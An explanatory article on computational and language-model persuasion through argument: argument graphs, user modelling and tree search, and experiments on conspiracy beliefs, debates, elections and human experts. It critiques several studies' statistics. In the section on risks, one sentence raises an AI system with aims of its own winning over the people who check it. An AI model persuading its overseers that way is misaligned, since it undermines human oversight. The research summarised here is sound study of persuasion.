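# Persuasion by AI Through Argument Alone

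## What does it mean to persuade by argument alone?

Persuasion is an attempt to get someone to believe or do something. A salesperson may flatter a customer or offer a discount as well as giving reasons to buy. In persuasion by argument alone, the persuader uses only reasons, making a claim, supporting it and answering objections. Computer scientists have built programs that do this in text, at first with arguments that people had written in advance. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their own arguments and can argue about almost any subject.

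### Arguments and the people who exchange them

Much of the vocabulary comes from Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London. In *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, Hunter (2016) calls the party trying to change a mind the persuader and the other party the persuadee. An automated persuasion system is a program that acts as the persuader, holding a dialogue with a user to get them to do (or not do) something, or to believe (or not believe) something. The dialogue distinguishes such a system from an advertisement or a political speech, which Hunter's slides *Computational Persuasion* (2016) list as one-way persuasion. A television advert, for example, does not change in response to a viewer's objections.

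An argument consists of a claim and its support. In the logical version of the definition, the support is a set of statements that do not contradict each other, that together entail the claim, and that are all needed to entail it. For example, the statements "the course is free for unemployed people" and "you are unemployed" support the claim "you can join the climbing course for free". The claim does not follow from either statement alone. If "climbing is popular" were added, the set would no longer meet the definition, because the claim follows without that statement.

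A counterargument attacks another argument, either by rebutting it or by undercutting it. A rebuttal denies the claim ("you cannot join for free, because the free places are gone"). An undercut denies part of the support ("you are not unemployed"), so the claim could still be true for some other reason.

Bad arguments count under these definitions. Hunter states that persuasion has no built-in rules, so inconsistent, irrational or untrue arguments count if they persuade, although they may backfire with some audiences and raise ethical problems. One of Hunter's examples is the argument that homeopathy must have something to it because it has lasted so long, which some people find convincing. Emotional arguments count too, since a statement like "your parents will be proud of you if you finish your thesis" gives a reason. "Argument alone" therefore limits the means of persuasion but doesn't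 require honesty.

### An exercise class, two objections and a free course

Hunter illustrates the idea with an invented dialogue. The system suggests that the user could join an exercise class to improve her health, and the persuasion goal is to get her to accept this. She objects that exercise classes are boring, so the system proposes an indoor climbing course as something more exciting. She replies that this is too expensive. The system asks whether she works, and she says no. It then tells her that the local sports centre runs a free climbing course for people registered as unemployed. It asks whether she would try it, and she says yes.

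The user in this example picks each objection from a menu, because Hunter assumed software that could not interpret free text. The designers therefore had to foresee objections such as "boring" and "too expensive" and write an answer to each. A user whose real trouble is a bad knee can't get help unless the designers foresaw that too.

The system asks the question about work to choose its next argument, though the question is not itself an argument. Mentioning the free course is the right answer to "too expensive" for an unemployed user, but is useless for somebody with a job. Even a system confined to argument has to ask about people to argue well with them. Designers typically store the possible moves in an argument graph, a diagram of which argument attacks which.

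In the 2016 version, the system concedes the user's "boring" objection and switches to another activity. *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) reprints the dialogue with a slightly different reply, in which the system asserts that exciting exercise classes exist and offers climbing as one of them. The change turns a concession into a rebuttal, though the user would probably notice little difference.

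The user says yes because Hunter wrote her lines. Hunter conjectured that dialogues this restricted could persuade real people, and called for experiments to test this.

### Three degrees of restriction

Discussions of AI persuasion often run together three kinds of system that differ in what the machine is free to do.

The stock-argument system in Hunter's example is the most restricted. It can send only sentences that people have written and approved beforehand, so it cannot give a compliment unless the stock includes one.

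An information-prompted model is a language model that writes its own text under an instruction to persuade with facts and evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this set-up as one of eight in an experiment where 19 models argued about British political issues with 76,977 adults. Their information prompt told the model to focus on giving plenty of high-quality facts and evidence.

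An unrestricted text persuader is the same kind of model, but free to choose its tactics. Two of the eight prompts in that experiment gave the model this freedom. One instructed it only to be as persuasive as possible. The other, called "Mega", described a range of strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, and drawing out the user's views at length before arguing, and let the model use any or none of them.

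The last two kinds of system do differ, but less sharply than it seems, because a model told to use facts may still include an anecdote. Even so, the instruction changes results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested a plain prompt and an information prompt as separate conditions, and the information prompt made Claude substantially more persuasive and GPT substantially less so. Averaging the two conditions, or quoting one as if it were the other, therefore misrepresents both models.

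Strictly speaking, "argument alone" describes only the stock-argument system, and even that imperfectly, because the words used to express an argument have a slant. Hunter's example is the choice between "freedom fighter" and "terrorist". But the slant is fixed in the stock-argument system, so a researcher can read every sentence before any user does, and can change which arguments the system selects without changing their wording.

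This is no longer possible with free text. A language model's replies to an objection also vary in whether they thank the user for raising it, how firmly they disagree and how much of the user's phrasing they echo. Sometimes the courtesy is deliberate. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) recounts that Costello and colleagues, in the best-known experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, instructed the chatbot to reply persuasively but respectfully. *Just the Facts* (2026), a later study of such dialogues, had a second model score the chatbot's opening message for rapport and empathy as well as its use of evidence, which would be pointless if the messages contained only evidence.

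Experimenters also can't easily change a model's arguments without changing its manner. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave models an information prompt and, in one condition, limited them to short messages sent at human typing speed. People rated the arguments in that condition as weaker. They also felt less understood, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. For a language model, "argument alone" fairly describes the instructions and the medium, since there is no face, voice or money involved, but it only roughly describes what reaches the reader.

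### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

"Changing someone's mind" can mean several things, which psychologists name separately. Newcastle University's *Theory of Planned Behaviour*, a guide to one of the most widely used theories of why people act, starts with beliefs about consequences, such as the belief that going to the gym will make you fit. An attitude is an overall evaluation of how desirable going to the gym seems. An intention is a readiness to go, or the amount of effort a person is willing to put in, and the behaviour is actually going.

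In the theory, a person's intention depends on three things: their attitude to the action, whether they think people important to them would approve of it, and how easy or hard they expect it to be. The distinction matters to a persuader, as Hunter's imaginary user shows. Her complaint of "boring" is about what the class would be like, so it belongs to her attitude. "Too expensive" concerns whether she can go at all, so even an excellent argument about the joys of climbing would not have answered it. Her final "yes" states an intention, and she may still not go to the sports centre.

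One step can be a poor predictor of another. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a famous case from 1934, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Virtually every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. LaPiere then wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all of those that replied said no. The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, since the people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who served the couple. Later research found that intentions predict behaviour fairly well when researchers ask about the specific action in question. But a gap remains, so for any result in this field it matters which of the four things the researchers measured.

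### How an experiment measures persuasion

The 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual design. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to a persuasive model or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterward, everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, and the researchers used the first ratings to make the estimate more precise.

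The control group is needed because people's second answers differ from their first for reasons unrelated to argument. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) defines a measure with no control, the "persuasion delta", which is the rating after the dialogue minus the rating before it, with the sign flipped where necessary so that a positive number means movement towards the persuader's side. The persuader argues for the proposition if the first rating is 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The measure is useful for following a single conversation, and the researchers asked for a new rating after every message. On its own, though, it would tend to overstate the persuader's effect. Someone who would normally answer 40, but happened to answer 30, is likely to give a higher answer next time, and that would count as movement towards the persuader's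 side.

In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with a model about a neutral, non-political topic, so both groups spent time typing to a partner. Participants may still have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find and answered accordingly. The researchers reply that part of the effect remained months later, which is hard to explain as politeness.

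In an invented example, 200 people rate the statement "I should join an exercise class" out of 100, and both halves of the sample average 40. One half then talks to a persuasion system and afterwards averages 52. The other half chats about films and afterwards averages 43. The first group rose by 12 points, but 3 of those would apparently have occurred without the persuasion system, so the effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points.

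That 9-point change is an average, so everyone may have moved by 9 points, or 18 people may have moved by 50 points while the other 82 didn't move. It is also an uncertain estimate. If individual ratings typically spread about 20 points around the average (the standard deviation), two groups of 100 give a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 3.5 to 14.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many people, which is why the serious studies recruit thousands.

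To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation. Here that gives 9 / 20 = 0.45 standard deviations. Ajzen and colleagues cite a review of 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

Effects on behaviour are also often measured in percentage points, but here the points measure the share of people who act. If 18 of the 100 persuaded people sign up for a class and 12 of the 100 others do, the effect is 6 percentage points. A 9-point shift in agreement and a 6-point rise in sign-ups are on different scales, so it makes no sense to call one of them bigger.

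### The two questions behind the subject

One question is whether reasons alone can move people to act. Hunter's programme depends on it, since the proposed uses include giving up smoking, finishing a course of antibiotics and driving within the speed limit. Hunter's own list of why drivers speed gives grounds for doubt. A counterargument might dislodge the belief "I am a good driver even if I speed", but "My friends laugh at me if I drive slowly" may be true, and no argument to the driver will stop the friends from laughing. For years, research on language models measured attitudes almost exclusively, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, so it could not settle the question. They asked people to sign real petitions and counted only those who went to a separate website, entered a name and email address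 and completed every step.

The other question is whether a machine that is very good at giving reasons is dangerous. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) worry partly about who will own such machines. A campaign or company with the best model could beat rivals who have the stronger case, and the firms that build the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their products will argue for. Fraudsters would no longer need a large staff, and an AI system with aims of its own might win over the people whose job is to check it. But the researchers also note that cheap, skilled advocacy could help a small charity against richer competitors, and that people who hear more facts may end up better informed. Tom Stafford is more optimistic in *Language models are persuasive, and that's a good thing* (2025).

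Much of this disagreement depends on whether the reasons are true and whether listeners can tell. A superb arguer is something like a superb teacher if arguments persuade mainly when they are sound, but Hunter's definition does not guarantee that they do.

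## How does an argument-only system choose its arguments, and does it persuade?

The stock-argument systems built before large language models could decide little except which argument to send next, so much of the research on them is about how to make that choice.

### Which arguments win

Designers usually started from a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung ignored the wording of arguments and looked only at which ones attack which. In his argument graph, written G = (A, R), A is the set of arguments and R is the set of attacks between them, recorded as ordered pairs. The pair (X, Y) means that X attacks Y, which a diagram shows as an arrow from X to Y. If another argument Z attacks X, then Z defends Y.

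The theory is meant to identify which arguments a person could reasonably hold together. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if, for each of its attackers, some member of the set attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. Roughly, an admissible set is a position with no internal contradictions and an answer to every objection.

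The same graph can have several admissible sets, and the empty set is always one of them. The most cautious way to choose one gives what Dung called the grounded extension. This method starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument they defend, and repeats this step with the enlarged set until there is nothing left to add. If the only two arguments in a graph attack each other, the grounded extension is empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from. Under less cautious definitions, either argument can be accepted.

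Hunter gives a small graph about smoking. The persuasion goal is "Giving up smoking will be good for your health". One objection is that the smoker's appetite will increase and they will put on too much weight. The system's reply is that a healthy eating course can prevent the weight gain. Another objection is that the smoker's anxiety will increase and they will lose too much weight. The reply is that a yoga class can help them manage the anxiety.

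Suppose a smoker raises only the objection about weight gain. Until the system replies, nothing attacks the objection, so it belongs to the grounded extension and the goal does not. The system then mentions the healthy eating course. Nothing attacks this argument, so it joins the extension. It also attacks the objection, which removes the objection from the extension and defends the goal. The goal therefore joins the extension, and the system wins. The result is the same if the smoker raises both objections and the system answers both.

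A system that relied on this theory would have a simple strategy, which is to answer every objection and have the last word.

### Why winning is not persuading

People don't follow the theory very closely. Under Dung's definitions, an argument is fully acceptable until an unanswered attack arrives, and becomes fully acceptable again once someone answers the attack. In experiments that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in 2010, participants saw argument graphs and rated their confidence in particular arguments. Hunter reports that confidence in an argument did not necessarily fall to zero when it was attacked, or recover fully when a new argument attacked the attacker. So a smoker who hears about the healthy eating course may still be less keen to quit than before the subject of weight arose. A persuader could weaken its case by drawing out an objection, even one it can answer well.

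*Comfort or safety?* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2019) gives an example in which a system wins the argument formally but might not persuade the user. The system proposes that the user cycle to work. The user objects that cycling in the city is dangerous and that rain will soak their clothes. The system answers that bright clothing makes cycling much safer and that work clothes can go in a bag. The user says that changing is a hassle, and the dialogue ends with the system replying that it is just a habit. The system has answered every objection, so its goal is in the grounded extension, but the user might still drive to work the next morning.

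Choosing arguments is hard partly because people believe some arguments and not others. On Dung's account, if argument B attacks argument A and nothing attacks B, only B is acceptable, but a user may find B implausible and go on believing A. The system may also not know which objection the user holds. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, imagine an adviser talking to a student who is reluctant to join a stop-smoking programme but won't explain why. Free yoga classes might help if the student expects to become anxious and lose weight, but they are a poor answer if the student expects to eat more while studying.

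Their repair uses the graph only to determine which arguments can answer which, and no longer to decide who has won. The system chooses among the possible answers using a user model, which estimates how much the user believes each argument and which subjects the user cares about.

### Estimating what the user believes

The belief part of the model gives each argument a number between 0 and 1. It starts from a probability distribution over all the sets of arguments a person might accept, and the belief in an argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it. A number above 0.5 means the person believes the argument to some degree, and a number below 0.5 means they disbelieve it.

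Nobody can know these numbers for a stranger, so the researchers estimated them from other people's answers. Their topic was whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. They wrote 146 arguments, drawing on newspapers and online forums, split them into 13 groups, and asked 80 people per group how much they agreed with each argument.

One argument was that everyone should contribute to university education because it is an investment in the whole country's economy. Ratings of how much people believed it fitted a mixture of two curves. A broad hump around the middle had 85% of the weight, and a curve that piles up at the extremes, mostly near complete disbelief, had the other 15%. An average would have hidden this pattern. When the system has to guess whether a new user believes the argument, it draws a number at random from the mixture.

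Beliefs also have to change during the dialogue. Suppose a goal has belief b and a single objection has belief c. If c is above 0.5, the objection lowers belief in the goal to a = b × (1 − c). If the system's reply then lowers belief in the objection to d, where d is at most 0.5, belief in the goal rises to a + (1 − d) × (1 − a).

In a worked example from Hadoux and colleagues, belief in the goal starts at 0.8 and belief in the objection at 0.6, so the objection lowers belief in the goal to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. A reply then lowers belief in the objection to about 0.43, and belief in the goal recovers to about 0.71. Rahwan's group found the same pattern of a partial fall and an incomplete recovery.

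The example doesn't quite follow the researchers' own rules, though. The rules as stated in the preprint cut belief in the objection to 0.18, and belief in the goal then recovers to 0.88, higher than where it began. So the formulas don't guarantee the incomplete recovery that the researchers wanted to reproduce. In the journal version, *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, they acknowledge that nobody had yet checked rules of this kind against data.

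### Estimating what the user cares about

A person can believe an argument and be unmoved by it. Hadoux and colleagues describe a volunteer raising money for a hospital who stops a passer-by near a university. The passer-by is probably a professor, and may well believe both that donations pay for cancer research and that they pay for hearing equipment. But the research is likely to matter more to someone who does research for a living, so the volunteer, who has only one chance, should mention the research.

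The researchers call such a priority a concern. At least 40 people per group labelled each argument about fees with the concerns it touched on, such as education, fairness or student finances. Another 110 people ranked the concerns, on average putting education first and government finances last. Asking every user to rank the whole list would have been tedious, so the researchers trained a program to predict the ranking from a user's age, sex, children, student status and answers to a ten-question personality test.

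The system can now score a dialogue. Whenever it sends an argument, it passes over others that would also have answered the user's objection. Suppose that, on average, a quarter of people would rank the concerns in those rejected arguments above the concern in the chosen one. The score for that step is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The concern score of a dialogue D is the average over all the system's replies, and the full reward is:

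Reward(D) = ConcernScore(D) × reinst(g)

Here g is the persuasion goal and reinst(g) is the predicted belief in it after the dialogue. With a concern score of 0.75 and a final belief of 0.8, the reward is 0.6. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, the reward is low if the dialogue covers the user's favourite subject but leaves them unconvinced, or if it convinces them but bores them.

### Looking ahead

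A reply that seems good now may lead to an objection that the system answers badly, so the system needs to look several moves ahead. In principle, it could map every possible dialogue as a tree that branches at each possible reply from the system or the user. But the two graphs for the fees debate had 106 and 119 arguments, and users could pick several objections at once, so the full tree would have been too large to handle.

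Monte Carlo Tree Search explores a sample of the tree instead. Programs that play the board game Go have also used it. Each round begins at the current point in the dialogue. The program favors moves that did well in earlier rounds but sometimes picks ones it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the explored part of the tree, it adds the possible next moves, then simulates a dialogue to the end. It calculates the reward for that dialogue and records it for every move that led there, so that good moves gradually stand out.

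To make the imaginary user behave something like a real one, the program draws a belief for each available objection from the survey data and keeps the objections that come out above 0.5. It ranks these by belief and concern and keeps only a random number from the top of the list, since people don't always voice everything they think. After 1,000 simulations, the system sends the real user the reply with the best expected reward. When the user answers, the search begins again from the new position. Users waited between half a second and five seconds for a reply.

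### Testing the system on university fees

Hadoux and colleagues compared this tailored system with a version that used the same graphs and rules but chose at random among the available arguments. They recruited British people whose first language was English, and ended up with 126 users of the tailored system and 119 of the random one.

Each user first moved a slider between −3 (against abolishing the fees) and 3 (for abolishing them), and could not choose 0. The system then took the opposite side. After each of its arguments, the user ticked one or more objections on a menu or, if none applied, one of two options to agree or disagree with the argument. The system had to answer everything in the user's first reply but could leave later objections unanswered, because long, exhaustive answers might drive people away. At the end, the user moved the slider again.

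| | Tailored system | Random system |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 126 | 119 |
| Mean shift towards the system's side, all dialogues | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Mean shift, system answered every objection | 0.165 (104 users) | 0.203 (77 users) |
| Mean shift, other dialogues | 0.152 (22 users) | 0.022 (42 users) |
| Mean shift, system defended the fees | 0.146 (100 users) | 0.094 (94 users) |
| Mean shift, system argued for abolition | 0.224 (26 users) | 0.309 (25 users) |
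| Users who moved towards the system's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Users who moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |

These shifts are small. The scale is 6 points long, so 0.162 is less than 3% of it, and the tailored system's lead of 0.023 is about 0.4%. More users moved towards the tailored system's side than towards the random system's, but more also moved away from it.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that tailoring works, because users' ratings changed by a statistically significant amount with the tailored system (p = 0.018) and not with the random one (p = 0.836). A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real change. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ. That requires testing the difference itself. The journal version of *Strategic argumentation dialogues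 for persuasion* comes close to such a test by comparing the two groups' final ratings, which did not differ significantly. The researchers called their system "superior" to the random one in the preprint's abstract, but in the journal abstract they write only that they compared the two.

Such similar averages would not normally give such different p-values. The likely explanation is that the researchers tested raw slider positions. A successful defence of the fees moves the slider to the left and a successful case for abolition moves it to the right, so the successes cancel out when all users are pooled. For the random system, the averages in the table give a net movement of (94 × 0.094 − 25 × 0.309) / 119, or about 0.01, even though its users moved 0.139 towards its side on average. The published test statistics also fit this explanation, since they are negative for the users whom the systems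 urged towards abolition, even though those users moved towards abolition on average.

The fairest comparison is probably among the people who wanted to abolish the fees, since they all heard the same side. In that group, the tailored system had the higher average (0.146 against 0.094), and only its change was significant (p = 0.004 against 0.165), so tailoring may have helped a little. Among the 51 people who wanted to keep the fees, the random system did better.

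The dialogues in which the system answered every objection are a useful test of Dung's theory, because the system formally won them all. In these dialogues, the random system had the larger mean shift. This does not prove that random replies are better, since the users' own choices helped determine which dialogues the system won. Across both systems, there were 181 of these wins, and only 53% of the users moved towards the system's position at all.

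In the study by Hadoux and colleagues, 51.58% of the 126 people who used the tailored system changed their belief in the intended direction, compared with 48.74% for the random system. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points either way. The paper's text mistakenly gives the figure for the tailored system as 55.77%, which in its table applies only to dialogues where the system answered every objection. The journal version repeats the mistake.

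The study also can't show how much either system persuaded people, only how the two compare. Because there was no control group and the systems always argued against the user's first rating, random variation in people's answers would look like persuasion, as it does with the "persuasion delta". The researchers didn't test a system that used only beliefs or only concerns, so even a clear success would not have shown which half of the user model was responsible.

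### Concerns without the rest of the machinery

Simpler systems that used concerns alone did better. For their study of city cycling, Hadoux and Hunter drew a graph of 51 arguments and sorted them under eight concerns, including safety, comfort and time. Fifty users talked with a system that picked replies to match their predicted concerns, and 49 talked with one that picked replies at random. Hadoux and Hunter report that matching made the dialogues more persuasive.

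The more detailed evidence is about eating meat. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019) began with a survey of 100 meat eaters, who saw six types of argument and ticked all the arguments that appealed to them. They ticked 55% of the arguments about harm to themselves from eating meat and 51% of those about benefits to themselves from eating less. The figures were 50% and 47% for arguments about harms and benefits to others, such as effects on the environment, and 33% for practical suggestions.

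Direct counterarguments, which contradict what the person has just said, got only 6%. For example, if someone eats meat because it tastes good, a direct counterargument is that raw meat doesn't, and that the flavour comes from the preparation and seasoning. Contradicting the other side is the basic move in an argument graph, so this result is discouraging for systems that do nothing else. However, the figure may exaggerate how weak these arguments are. In an earlier round, where meat eaters saw one type of argument at a time and judged how well each communicated its message, they chose 38% of the direct counterarguments.

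In the survey, people also seemed to prefer arguments about their own concerns. Those whose main concern was health ticked 120 of the 168 arguments they were shown about personal consequences, but only 70 of the 336 others. However, the researchers had inferred each person's concern from the reasons they gave for those same choices, so some of the match was inevitable.

Their chatbots provide a better test, because users stated their concern before they saw any arguments. Each of four chatbots talked to 50 meat eaters. Users first said whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-step scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". They then said whether meat's effect on their health or its effect on the environment and animals worried them more. The concern-matched chatbots sent 12 arguments on the chosen subject, while the comparison chatbots sent six on each. Afterwards,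 users answered the first question again.

The researchers ran the comparison twice, with slightly different scripts. With the first script, willingness to eat less meat rose by an average of 0.64 of a step among users of the matched chatbot and 0.20 among users of the comparison chatbot. It rose for 28 of the 50 users in the matched group and 12 of the 50 in the comparison group (p = 0.001). With the other script, the chatbot responded to each agreement by asking "Why do you eat meat then?", which annoyed many people. The average increases were 0.44 for the matched group and 0.10 for the comparison group, with 22 and 8 users becoming more willing (p = 0.002). Across both scripts, ten users of the comparison chatbots became less willing to eat less meat, but no users of the matched chatbots did.

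Users of the matched chatbot disagreed with as many arguments as the others did, about 3.5 out of 12 with the first script, so matching did not make the arguments more believable. People seem to have agreed with the off-topic arguments just as often but to have been less inclined to act on them. This supports Hadoux and colleagues' decision to model belief and concern separately, though their own experiment provided little evidence for it.

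One likely reason concerns mattered so much more here than in the fees experiment is that Chalaguine and colleagues asked people what worried them, whereas the fees system inferred it from personality and background. Hadoux and colleagues concede that they never checked, for fees, whether the inferred concerns guided users' choice of arguments. Another likely reason is that the question was easier. People can say they might consider eating less meat without committing to anything, and the researchers did not follow up on what anyone ate.

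The chatbots in the meat study could not understand what users wrote. When someone disagreed with an argument, the chatbot asked why, recorded the answer and moved on to the next argument on its list, whatever the answer had been. Users still believed they were having an argument. The study is good evidence that choosing the right subject helps to persuade people, but it doesn't show whether answering their objections well also helps.

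### Learning from data, and doing without the menu

To learn how people argue, Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus ran studies with participants and used machine learning to predict a person's next move in a discussion, as Hunter describes. According to Hadoux and colleagues, the pair's later paper, *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion* (2016), uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error.

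Hadoux and colleagues describe a 2020 chatbot by Lisa Chalaguine and Hunter that let users type their own views on university fees instead of choosing from a menu. The chatbot looked for the closest match among more than 1,000 arguments collected from the public and replied with a counterargument that appeared to address the same concern. It was more persuasive than a baseline system, but it could recognise only objections already in its collection.

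Building stocks of arguments like these took many people. For the fees system, the researchers needed about 1,040 people to rate the arguments, 520 to label the concerns and 110 to rank them, all for one topic in one country. That total of roughly 1,670 is nearly seven times the 245 people whose dialogues they analysed. Even so, about one user in six chose the option of disagreeing for a reason not on the menu, which the system could neither ask about nor use.

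With a large language model, users can type any objection instead of choosing from a menu. The model writes a reply instead of selecting one from a fixed stock, even on subjects for which nobody has drawn an argument graph. By early 2024, Castagna and colleagues judged that the various versions of ChatGPT outperformed chatbots based on formal argumentation. They also noted that people cannot see why a language model gave the reply it did. A designer of the fees system could look up which objection an argument answered, which concern it touched and its expected reward in the search. Experimenters also no longer have a complete list of the available arguments, so they cannot compare the model with a system that picks from the same list at random.

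## How far do a language model's arguments move beliefs, and for how long?

The university-fees chatbot shifted its users' views by less than 3% of the scale. Language models shift views much more. In the largest test against human experts, a conversation of about 14 minutes with a language model moved the average person by roughly 13 points out of 100, more than champion debaters did. Most of that shift had disappeared when the researchers checked again 5 to 10 months later.

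### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The experiment that drew attention to the subject tested believers in conspiracy theories, who were thought to be nearly immune to argument. According to a popular psychological account, people believe these theories because they satisfy a need, such as for control or certainty, so counterevidence has little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the counterevidence had been too generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may miss the reason that matters to a particular person.

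A language model can respond to whatever reasons a person gives for a belief. In one study, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who leaned towards believing it. In the treatment group, the model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group chatted with it about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

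In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group no longer leaned towards believing their theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers asked participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings just after the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

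The researchers later had to correct the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the main problem was that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say a reanalysis upholds the findings. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190. Belief still falls by about 20% of its starting level, and the effect is still present after two months. The point estimates above come from the original analysis, so they may be slightly off.

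### Debates and elections

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for short, timed debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant and argued for a randomly assigned side. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

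GPT-4 did best when it had the personal information. Compared with debates between two humans who had none, it raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent's side by 81.2%. The researchers also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644), leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 of a step, or 9% of the length of the scale. The 81.2% and 64.4% figures do not mean that opinions moved that much further.

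Without personal information, GPT-4's estimated odds of persuading someone were 21.9% higher than a human's, but the margin of error ran from −16% to +77%, so it may have been no better than a human. Having the information did not make humans more persuasive.

The debate format also makes these results hard to apply elsewhere. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, people tended to finish more attached to the side they had been defending. Having to argue for a position seems to have persuaded them more than their opponent did. Part of GPT-4's lead therefore comes from avoiding this shift, which would not arise in an ordinary conversation where people say what they think.

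Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of work by Lin and colleagues, describes experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became slightly more supportive, and the effect was stronger on people who had opposed the candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the researchers measured what they said about the candidates, not how they voted.

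### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Unlike these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study compared a model with human experts who had a proven talent for persuasion. Each conversation was about one of 10 British policy stances, which the debaters had chosen by vote as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. Each participant's score, before and after the conversation, was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100.

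A website matched each participant on arrival with a human persuader, an AI persuader or the neutral control chat. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, used the information prompt.

To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers, who joined in a later study, worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

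| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Humans' effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random lay people | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 extra per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 extra per conversation; three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
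| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The extra payment was £15 multiplied by the ratio of the debater's effect to the AI's, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned an extra £15 per conversation.

The last two columns add up to the AI's own effect, which is about 13 points in every row. Elite debaters beat random lay people by 3.6 points, so talent, practice and money did help the humans, but the AI beat the debaters by a wider margin.

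A few individuals could still be far more persuasive than the average, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in their first two studies. The largest human effect was 9.9 points, for a debater who had by then received coaching, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same analysis. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, whereas about 16 would be expected by chance if the humans had been as persuasive as the AI.

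Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. These raw shares include people who would have switched to supporting it anyway when asked a second time.

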